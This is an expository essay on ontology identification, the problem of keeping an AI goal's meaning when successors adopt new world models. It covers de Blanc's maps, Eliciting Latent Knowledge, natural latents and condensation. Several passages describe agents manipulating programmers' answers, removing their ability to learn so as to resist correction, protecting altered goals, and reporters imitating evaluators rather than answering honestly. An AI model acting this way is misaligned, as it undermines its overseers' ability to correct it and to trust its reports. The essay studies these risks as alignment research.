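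The tutorial raises the possibility of a prior over the ways a utility function might rebind itself, which would be something like *q*. Arbital's main article favours asking the programmers over optimising for a mixture of readings, especially when the readings call for different strategies. In this example, an agent that asks and learns the correct reading before it chooses can expect 120*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 + 20*q*. At *q* = 7/9, that is nearly 16 units more than it can expect without asking.

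Under the same formula, the expected score rises with *q*, so an agent whose goal will become whatever the programmers answer has an incentive to steer them towards the broad reading. Arbital lists as open work an analysis showing that an agent would lack this incentive if it treated the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact that its decisions cannot influence. The agent also has to find its programmers in the new model before it can ask them anything. If its old definition says that programmers are made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the problem that made the question necessary may also prevent the agent from asking it. The tutorial therefore warns that a botched identification could disable the system's means of recovering from errors.

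### Errors over many hand-overs

A system that improves itself repeatedly may face such choices many times. Suppose, for illustration, that each hand-over keeps the meaning of the goal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The meaning then survives 100 hand-overs with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the probability drops below one half after 69. For a 90% chance of keeping the meaning through all 100, each hand-over would need to keep it with a probability of about 0.999.

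Nobody has measured the figure of 0.99, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If every hand-over uses the same translation method, the errors are likely to share a cause. If the method has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that appears on first use, and otherwise never fails, it would keep the meaning through all 100 hand-overs with probability 0.99. The risk might also fall as the agents become more capable. If it were 0.01 at the first hand-over and fell to a tenth of its previous value at each later one, the total risk would stay below 0.012 however long the chain became.

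Errors might also be reversible. If each hand-over had a 5% chance of restoring a meaning that an earlier one had lost, the probability of having the right meaning would never fall below 5/6. But someone has to want the repair, and by Omohundro's argument, a successor with an altered goal will protect that goal. The correction would therefore probably have to come from people, or from an earlier agent that could still intervene.

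There is some evidence that a single error can affect every later generation of a self-improving system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. The experiment used a contaminated benchmark containing tasks with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The editing agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. This was a security fault and involved no change of ontology, so it bears on the meaning of goals only by analogy.

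Pu and colleagues also warn that a change to the mechanism of improvement may invalidate earlier verification. A success rate measured over the first ten hand-overs might therefore be of little use in predicting the eleventh. But many rewrites will not affect the agent's ontology, so 100 rewrites may include only a few chances to lose the goal. Treating meaning as either kept or lost is also crude, because the broad and narrow readings of "diamond" differ greatly over plan B and hardly at all over a natural gemstone.

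### Does self-improvement require a solution?

The conclusion depends on all five premises, and several of them could fail.

A fixed ontology would make premise 3 false. De Blanc objects that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, but the agent may only need to fix the part of its ontology that its goal refers to. Arbital concedes that programmers might be able to handle the problem in systems whose routine updates leave certain levels of the model intact, or come with a defined relation between the old model and the new. It also counts ontology identification among the problems "more likely to be averted in practice". The argument is therefore strongest for systems that are free to reorganise everything they know.

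Goals about sense data alone avoid the mismatch in premise 2, as long as the successor keeps the same sensors. An agent that wanted its webcam to show diamonds could pass this goal to a successor with no loss of meaning, but the goal would only be a proxy for what its designers wanted.

Premise 5 would matter much less if capable systems tended to develop the same concepts, since the link would then take almost no work to establish. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but adds that the correspondence may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". Shared concepts would help with ordinary diamonds but might not settle the choice between plan A and plan B.

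The predecessor could also hand over a procedure for finding out what to value, rather than a goal stated in its own terms. The commenter on Arbital who objected to the diamond example had this kind of approach in mind. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently raised much the same objection, and that MIRI researchers, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification that the commenter had not seen in print.

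A similar exchange took place under *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, an Alignment Forum post that divides the problem of learning human values into parts, one of which is ontology identification. A reader seemed to think that any system able to model human mistakes correctly would also cope with mistakes caused by differences between the human's and the AI's ontologies. If so, a good enough model of human mistakes would make a separate solution to ontology identification unnecessary. The post's author mostly agreed and was unsure whether the division was the right one, but kept working on ontology identification partly because easier versions of it seemed useful outside value learning.

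Even if all five premises hold, they also do not establish the conclusion. They show only that each hand-over between different ontologies needs a link that works in that case. A general method would provide one, but so might a careful translation between a particular pair of models. Chemists kept using the word "carbon" after they discovered isotopes, even though they had no general theory of how concepts survive scientific change.

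A hand-over might also preserve the goal by luck. The outcome would be good, but the predecessor would have had no grounds to expect it. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about justified confidence than as a claim about what will happen. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein want designers to have a formal understanding of why they can trust a system, not merely a system that appears to work. Meeting their standard does not always require a general solution to ontology identification, but it does require some reason to believe that the link holds in cases nobody has checked.

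### Preserving a goal and having the right one

If the predecessor finds a perfect link, its successor will have exactly the same goal, but this may not be the goal the designers intended. They might have wanted pure carbon-12 diamond because it conducts heat better, but trained the first agent on natural stones, from which it learned to value carbon of any kind. After a hundred faultless hand-overs, the latest successor would still value carbon of any kind. Every hand-over would count as a success under the tiling theorems, which concern only whether an agent has a motive to change.

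Soares describes a more worrying case, in which designers train a system on labelled examples of happy people, but it learns to give high ratings to cheap machines that imitate happiness. The system might predict that more training data would lower these ratings and lead it to build fewer of the machines, which would be a loss by its current ratings. If it can modify itself, it may therefore remove the part that learns from new data. This would make its goal more stable, but it would also make the designers' mistake harder to correct.

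Greater intelligence does not solve this problem. Both papers point out that people can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraception is wrong. A system might likewise understand what its designers meant and have no motive to act on it. Making the agent uncertain about its values helps only partly. Soares and Fallenstein observe that such an agent could learn from people but would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework that governs its uncertainty, even if that framework contained a mistake.

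The problem of ontology identification arises when the designers give the first agent its goal, and again whenever an agent passes the goal to a successor with a new world model. A method that worked only for successors would preserve any mistake in the original goal. The designers could still correct that mistake later if each agent passed on a willingness to accept correction, but successors would then have to recognise, in their own world models, the people entitled to correct them.

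## Methods for translating goals into a new world model

The most direct way to link an old ontology to a new one is to construct an explicit translation map, a rule that matches states of the new world model to states of the old one. The predecessor then gives each new state the utility of its counterpart. It can calculate the map from the structure of the two models, search the new model for something that fits a description, or train a system to translate from examples.

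### De Blanc's maps between finite models

De Blanc worked out the translation for very small world models. A programmer writes a utility function for one ontology that people can understand. A program then translates it into every other ontology the agent might adopt, ideally before anyone switches the agent on. For simplicity, de Blanc considers only an old ontology O₀ and a new one O₁.

Each ontology is a finite state model, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of states that the agent does not see directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world enters a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action *x*, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of each new state given the previous one. An output matrix A lists the probability of each observation given the new state. Both models share the same actions and observations, because these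 belong to the agent's body and not to its theories.

The translation map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new utility of a state *s* is

U′(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) × U(r),

where the sum covers all the old states *r*.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend on how states behave, not on their names. Two models with the same structure should translate into each other perfectly, and two similar models almost perfectly. To test how well each model can replace the other, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the prediction back, the result should match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree about observations.

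The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions *p* and *q*, it is D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), which is zero when they are identical and large when *q* gives little probability to something that *p* considers likely. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ_x [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

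(The printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which would multiply matrices of the wrong sizes. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so square 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

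De Blanc's program started with random maps and adjusted them little by little to reduce the total. It settled on different answers from different starting points, and the best of ten runs produced this map:

| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
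| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc concedes that someone could conceivably prefer new square 4, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

The fit is worse in the middle. An agent on new square 3 that moves left will certainly reach new square 2. If it predicts the move through the old model, it gives new square 2 a probability of only about 0.35 and the left end about one half. Translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the two ends, but new square 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28. De Blanc's remark that this round trip nearly recovers a state therefore does not hold for every state.

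These errors do no harm in the example because the goal square has its own observation. If the goal had been to stand on old square 3, the same map would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of 0.496, so the agent would go to the square next to the right end. But the goal might have been meant as the third square from the left, and nothing in either model favours one description over the other.

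De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large ontologies. The paper leaves open how to handle continuous models, steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. The last gap matters for a successor because it may well have new sensors.

The method also cannot separate states that behave alike. Suppose the old model distinguishes a vault that holds a diamond from one that holds a perfect fake, and the two states produce the same observations and respond to actions in the same way. Swapping them in the map leaves the total unchanged, so the total cannot be used to pick the right match, even though the agent's goal depends on it.

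### Finding the goal by description

A designer could instead describe the valued thing well enough for a program to find it in any model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. Hibbard concedes that such a description may match nothing in that model, so the agent works properly only if what the description assumes about the world is true.

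Arbital suggests describing a carbon atom in a diamond as a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, which shares some of its parts with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. A program could search the model for anything that fits this description, and search again whenever the model changed. The designers would need to know roughly how the model would represent such a thing, so Arbital proposes limiting the agent to hypotheses written in a language that lets people search them for causes and categories. The agent could then look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the simplest hypothesis in a readable language might simulate an unreadable program.

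The difficulty of matching old concepts to new ones depends on how they are related. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a master's thesis in philosophy, ranks three relations by difficulty. The easiest is a bridge law, a rule that equates a term in one theory with a term in the other, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Matching is harder when many different things can realise the same concept, as different patterns of brain activity can all be pain. Pärnpuu considers it hardest when the old and new concepts have no logical connection, and gives the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's as an example.

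De Blanc's approach makes the differences in this ranking look smaller. A map from new states to old ones can send any number of brain states to "pain", so their variety alone is not an obstacle, though someone still has to find out which brain states belong there. The method compares predictions, and Newton's and Einstein's theories make similar predictions about most everyday observations. It would return some map between the two theories, but that would not settle whether "mass" kept its meaning.

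A translation that goes slightly wrong may be more dangerous than one that fails completely. Pärnpuu reproduces a table by Stuart Armstrong, who saw no danger in an AI that could no longer understand the world, and little in one whose scrambled goal concerned things it could not influence. Armstrong rated a goal with a lot of noise added as the most dangerous, because people would have trouble detecting the change.

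### AIXI-atomic and the rebinding problem

All of these methods translate a goal into a new model, but an agent with a fixed set of hypotheses may never adopt one. The agent that Arbital calls AIXI-atomic has this problem even though its goal is perfectly readable, because it can only consider universes made of classical atoms.

Arbital describes an agent for which the task is as easy as possible. The agent models the world using physics from about 1900, corrected to reproduce everything its programmers have observed. It can also work out what it would experience in any simulated universe by reading off the simulated photons that hit its webcam. To choose an action, it simulates every atomic universe consistent with its evidence, counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms in each, and weights the counts by probability. Its programmers can identify the diamonds in every hypothesis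 it considers.

After seeing quantum experiments, the agent comes to believe that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating everything it observes. This belief lets it predict experiments as well as a physicist can, so its programmers can't tell from its predictions that anything is wrong. But it believes the diamonds in our universe are patterns in the computer's memory, so its utility function doesn't count them. It cares only about diamonds outside the computer, in a universe it has almost no evidence about.

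De Blanc's method would not help at this stage. If the programmers supplied a quantum model, the best map would pair each state of the quantum universe with the state of the giant computer that simulates it, because the two behave almost identically. The translated goal would still be about atoms outside the computer. The predecessor therefore has to translate from the model it held before it changed that model to fit the new evidence.

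According to Arbital, nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for rebinding, the step of restating the old goal in terms of nuclei and electrons. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate for tiny models, but it takes both ontologies as given. To rebind its goal, an agent must first take seriously a hypothesis that the goal does not yet cover, then extend the goal before acting on that hypothesis. Otherwise it will behave like the successor that chose a gram of old-style diamond over a galaxy of real diamond.

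### Learning the translation from examples

A modern neural network's world model consists of billions of learned numbers, so nobody can write out a map for it by hand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider training a system to do the translation. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, described the core difficulty in its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to ontology identification. In the report, the weaker party is a human and the stronger one an AI system, but a predecessor that trains its successor is in much the same position as the human.

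"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A neural network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

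The proposed remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". People can label only the cases they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it will be right about the rest. If it is, the reporter does the same job as de Blanc's φ. It restates the stronger model's knowledge in the weaker party's terms, so the old utility function can score the answers.

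Two very different reporters would pass this training.

- The *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's model. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories it falls under, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
- The *human simulator* reads only the video and the plan, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

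The direct translator's and the human simulator's answers agree whenever people can tell what happened, and differ when a plan fools people. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

Better labels help only up to a point. People who plan an act of tampering could label it themselves, since they know what they did. A reporter could still match these labels by reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, and it would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict something may take far less work than producing an explanation people can follow. People could also adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and they would then face an ontological crisis of their own.

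Christiano and colleagues also look for ways to penalise the human simulator during training, such as preferring simpler reporters. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only the connections between concepts. But as the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, and the connections may become more complicated without any obvious limit. The penalty would then favour the simulator. In a chain of successors, the incentive to learn the wrong reporter would therefore grow with the gap between the predecessor and its successor.

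*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats penalising computation as more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while a simulator has to reason through the human model each time. It could not rule out that the penalty would work with a well-chosen set of training cases. It deliberately rejects a method as soon as it can describe one plausible case in which the method fails, so its counterexamples show that a method lacks a guarantee, but not how often it would fail in practice.

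### Work on elicitation since 2021

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express part of this argument as theorems. They represent the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. They call an agent honest if it reports the value it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to conditions in its environment.

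They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the answers the evaluator expects instead of honest ones. Even with perfect feedback during training, the training method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training and the method has no preference among agents that do well in training. In one of their examples, engineers correctly label programs as working or broken. An agent trained on these labels could learn either to detect broken programs or to predict what an engineer would say, and the difference appears only when a bug is too subtle for the engineers to notice.

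Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so their model has no ontology mismatch and translation is trivial. Even then, training on labels can produce the wrong reporter. A perfect theory of ontology identification would therefore not solve this problem for a predecessor that learns its translation from labels. The theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible, and it does not apply to methods that favour some reporters because of how those reporters work internally. Friedl and colleagues add that a mismatch might make honesty hard even to define, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

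Several groups have since built systems that resemble reporters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text. In one test, they had to recover a secret word that the other model had learned to hint at but never state. The researchers knew the word, so success shows that a reporter can reveal something hidden, but not that it can translate a concept its users lack.

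*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes its training labels from separate procedures for analysing a network rather than from human judgements about the world. This weakens the incentive to imitate a human judge, but the explanations can only be as good as the procedures that supply the labels.

Another approach needs no labels. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a natural language autoencoder trains one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. This is a round trip like the one de Blanc used to check φ and φ⁻¹. However, the descriptions include false claims about the text that produced the activation, and further training does not make these less frequent. Evidently, a pair of maps can preserve a lot of information even when the words in between are partly wrong.

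*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. The model has to extrapolate because training includes no ideal evaluator. It might learn to give true answers, or to give whatever the best evaluator in training would have accepted. Friedl and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that feedback on answers alone could determine which of these it learns.

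### When two representations express the same goal

A predecessor with a translation would still need a way to judge it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Abel and Ho treat the numbers in a reward or utility function as the form of a goal, and the preferences among policies that those numbers produce as its meaning. Two functions express the same goal if they rank policies the same way.

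Many changes of form are harmless on this account. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant, such as doubling it and adding 7, doesn't change the ranking. The choice of scale matters only when an agent averages over several candidate translations, as in the carbon-14 example.

Potential-based reward shaping changes the form much more and still leaves the best behaviour the same. A trainer gives an agent extra rewards along the way to help it learn. To do this safely, the trainer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

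[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Each policy's total reward then changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Abel and Ho illustrate the rule with a marathon runner who also wants to beat the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving but not penalized for getting slower, the best strategy is to slow down and speed up again forever. A matching penalty for getting slower removes this incentive.

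The proof holds regardless of which states follow which, so a successor could revise its beliefs about what its actions do and the shaped reward would still express the original goal. But the reward and the potentials are both defined over states, so the result does not cover a successor whose model has different states.

Some goals cannot be translated into a less expressive language. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express every division of policies into good and bad. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does. Each room has a left and a right button, and a policy is good only if it presses the same button in both. A policy's value is the sum of one part for each room, so the values of "left, left" and "right, right" have the same total as the values of "left, right" and "right, left". The two good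 policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the two bad ones. A successor that could represent goals only through such rewards could not represent this goal, even if it described the rooms exactly as its predecessor did.

Comparing policies during a hand-over still requires a translation map, even though policies concern only observations and actions. If the successor keeps the same sensors and motors, both agents can rank the same policies without agreeing on what the world is made of. However, the ranking depends on beliefs as well as goals. A diamond maximiser that prefers mining to pressing graphite might reverse that preference after learning more chemistry, even though its goal is unchanged. To isolate the goal, the predecessor would have to apply both utility functions to the same predicted outcomes of each policy. Each function is defined only in the terms of its own world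 model, so applying both requires a map between those terms.

A limited comparison is still useful because it can expose a bad translation, though it cannot confirm a good one. Friedl and colleagues define a form of ambiguity in which two utility functions recommend the same policies in every training environment but very different ones elsewhere.

The same caution applies to simplified world models. Abel and Ho describe work on models that leave out whatever makes no difference to the agent's choices, as a driver can ignore bicycle paths. The driver's model would be useless to the same person on a bicycle. Similarly, a successor that simplifies its model to suit its current tasks may discard a distinction that its goal will depend on later.

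### Chimpanzees and borderline cases

A translation can also settle a question of value that the old goal never raised. Arbital illustrates this objection with chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but once they learn that minds have parts, they have to restate what they value in terms of brain regions and abilities. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human. It can plan and feel empathy, but it lacks recursive language, which nests sentences inside sentences. People could know these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Any new definition of "person" will either include or exclude chimpanzees, so whoever writes it will answer that question, perhaps without noticing.

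An automatic method such as de Blanc's program would also assign a value to a chimpanzee. If the old model contained only people and objects, the program would represent a chimpanzee as whatever mixture of the two best predicted its behaviour, perhaps 0.6 of a person. The old utility function would then give it 0.6 of a person's value. But that figure would measure how well predictions made for people fit chimpanzees, which is no guide to how much anyone ought to care about them.

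In reply, Arbital separates the formal part of the problem from the borderline cases. Researchers could first ask how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and have the agent ask its programmers about any others. Christiano and colleagues similarly seek correct answers only to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew the facts.

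Another suggested method is to find clear questions near the unclear ones by asking why something looks the way it does. An AI system might model a chair as constantly changing fields and have no concept of a lasting object. If someone secretly replaces the chair with a copy, the system would still be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, people may disagree about whether an object assembled atom by atom is a strawberry, but it certainly did not grow on a strawberry plant.

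Christiano and colleagues think that clear cases may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people recognisably alive and well, those people can decide the hard questions later, and a future in which it is debatable whether anyone is alive has already gone wrong. This argument is persuasive for a system that protects something, because such a system can treat every doubtful case as a failure. A diamond maximiser could also keep to clear cases by making only carbon-12 diamond, but it would make less diamond.

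No single rule for doubtful cases is cautious for every goal. If a system is unsure whether chimpanzees count as people, the cautious choice is to exclude them when its goal is to create happy people, but to include them when its goal is not to harm people. A predecessor that leaves that question open still has to decide how its successor should treat chimpanzees in the meantime.

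## The view that capable systems converge on the same concepts

A predecessor would have much less translating to do if its successor's world model were bound to contain the concepts the predecessor's goal depends on, even if the two models differed in everything else. A well-known reason to doubt this is the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, accept Quine's point but think that minds agree far more than it suggests. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one agent can guarantee that another agent's concepts will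 contain its own.

### Mediation and redundancy

One version of this view treats concepts as latent variables, which an agent does not observe directly but posits to explain patterns in what it does observe. It considers two agents that learn models of the same environment. The latents in their models may look nothing alike, but the agents give the same probability to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂, which usually come from different places or times, and they agree on where X₁ ends and X₂ begins.

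A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent given its value. For example, an early roll of a loaded die helps predict a later one only because it reveals something about how the die is loaded. Someone who already knew how the die was loaded would learn nothing more about the later roll from the early one.

A latent is *redundant* if an observer could work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour.

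Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Two well-separated chunks of the gas give the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the motions in the other.

Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to always agree about something and to be otherwise unrelated, which is rare outside textbook examples.

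### Two observers of one coin

Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Alice's latent is the coin's exact chance of landing heads. Bob's latent is only which side comes up more often. Alice's latent mediates between the two runs, because the flips are independent given that chance. Bob's latent is nearly redundant, because both runs will have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair.

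Here, Alice's latent obviously contains Bob's. But the same conclusion follows from mediation and redundancy alone, so it also holds for latents that nobody knows how to interpret. Call Alice's latent *A* and Bob's *B*, and suppose for now that each run reveals *B* exactly.

1. *B* is a function of X₁, and it is also a function of X₂.
2. X₁ and X₂ are independent given *A*. Any function of X₁ is therefore independent of any function of X₂ given *A*.
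3. *B* is one of the functions on each side, so *B* is independent of itself given *A*.
4. For any value *b*, this means that P(*B* = *b* | *A*) = P(*B* = *b* | *A*)². Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of *B* is either certain or impossible once *A* is known.

Alice's latent *A* determines Bob's latent *B* because *A* contains all the information the two runs share, including *B*.

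The argument requires only that Bob's latent satisfy redundancy and Alice's satisfy mediation. If both latents were natural, each would determine the other. In the coin example they do not, because neither a thousand flips nor knowing which side is ahead determines the coin's exact bias.

The guarantee also requires redundancy. Alice could have used the first run, X₁, as her latent. It mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. For Bob's latent to be recoverable from every latent that mediates, it must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone.

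### When the conditions hold approximately

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for error. They measure what remains unknown by entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record a quantity, and write H(*B* | *A*) for the entropy left in *B* once *A* is known. The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and ones that make X₁ and X₂ independent given *A*. The redundancy error ε_red is the most entropy that either observation, taken alone, leaves in *B*. Then

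H(*B* | *A*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see why, suppose someone knows *A* and then sees X₁. At most ε_red of *B* is still unknown to them. They learn at most ε_med about X₂ from X₁, and at most ε_red of *B* would be unknown given X₂, so they learn at most ε_med + ε_red about *B* from X₁. Adding what they learn to what is still unknown shows that someone who knows only *A* is missing at most ε_med + 2ε_red of *B*.

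For the coin, suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that Bob's latent is the majority in the first run. The mediation error is zero. The first run determines the majority exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, H(*B* | *A*) is therefore at most about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation gives a true value of about 0.04 bits.

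Nearly all of the average uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Knowing the exact bias of one of these coins barely helps predict which side will win the first run, but for nearly all the other coins it determines the winner.

The size of the errors also depends on how the observers divide their evidence. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its loading, so the loading is far from redundant across 1,000 separate rolls, but it is nearly redundant across two batches of 500.

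### Why a capable system might track natural latents

So far the result is only that Alice's latent contains enough information to recover Bob's. The convergence view is the stronger claim that capable systems will actually use the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this, which they present as intuitions rather than theorems.

A natural latent is the least information that mediates between two observations. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, but can use only a little information about the first part, has an incentive to keep the natural latent and little else. A natural latent is also the most information about the observations that can be recovered from either one alone. A system that must keep working when one of its inputs is faulty has an incentive to track whatever its inputs agree on.

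Many things people value seem to fit this description. Wentworth and Lorell expect that when one feature of the world lasts while everything around it gets scrambled, that feature will be a natural latent between the earlier and later states. For example, a diamond on a table will still be a diamond tomorrow, after the air and dust around it have moved unpredictably. A friend can be recognised by face, voice or handwriting. A successor that lost track of such things would predict the world worse than its predecessor did, which is the best reason to think that a goal about them could be found again.

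### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) leads to a similar conclusion about whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, contrasts it with compression. A compression program makes a file as short as it can, but a reader usually has to unpack the whole file to look up one fact. Condensation organises the data so that a reader can answer particular questions with little effort.

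Demski pictures an information desk where clerks answer from notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions that visitors may ask. A visitor asks several questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The score is the total amount of text fetched, regardless of how much is stored. If the notes on fluid mechanics and on population dynamics both rely on differential equations, moving the equations to a third notebook with both tags improves the score, because a visitor who asks about both subjects then receives them only once. In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are latent variables and their length is their entropy. A notebook's length includes only the information it adds to the more widely tagged notebooks fetched with it.

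*Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic carries one bit of information and each word adds one more. The table shows how many bits each of three ways of filing this data requires.

| Question | Least possible | Each word filed separately | Topic tagged for all three words | Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only |
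|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Of the three filings, only the one that treats the topic as a concept about all three words reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls an organisation with this property a perfect condensation.

Eisenstat's main theorem compares two condensations of the same data. If both are perfect, then for any group of questions, the latents in one that bear on the whole group determine the corresponding latents in the other. With only two questions, this is the coin argument, and the notebook the questions share is a natural latent between their answers. If both condensations are nearly perfect, the latents match approximately. *Elementary condensation* notes that two good condensations may spread the same information differently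 between their more general and more specific notebooks. Its author has not yet checked the theorem on trained models.

Matching latents one to one requires further conditions. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives an example with many loaded dice, where each observation is the sum of two different dice. If each die contributes to enough of the sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same sums, any good condensation should recover the individual dice.

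Other data allow only a looser match. For example, two agents might summarise a path that moves up or down at random at each step. One records the path's height at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on, while the other divides the path at different places. None of their latents correspond exactly, but a few heights from one summary are enough to estimate any height in the other with fair confidence. Eisenstat describes this as a few-to-one relation. This would be enough to carry over a goal, since a utility function can take several latents as input.

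Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. Suppose the three questions are how one fair coin landed, how a second one landed, and whether the two match. Each answer carries one bit, but any two answers determine the third, so all three carry only two bits. If the answers are filed separately, a visitor who asks all three questions has to read three bits instead of two. Recording both coin results in one shared notebook fixes this, but a visitor who asks only one question then has to read two bits instead of one. No way of filing the answers reaches the minimum every time, and the theorem is much less useful in such cases.

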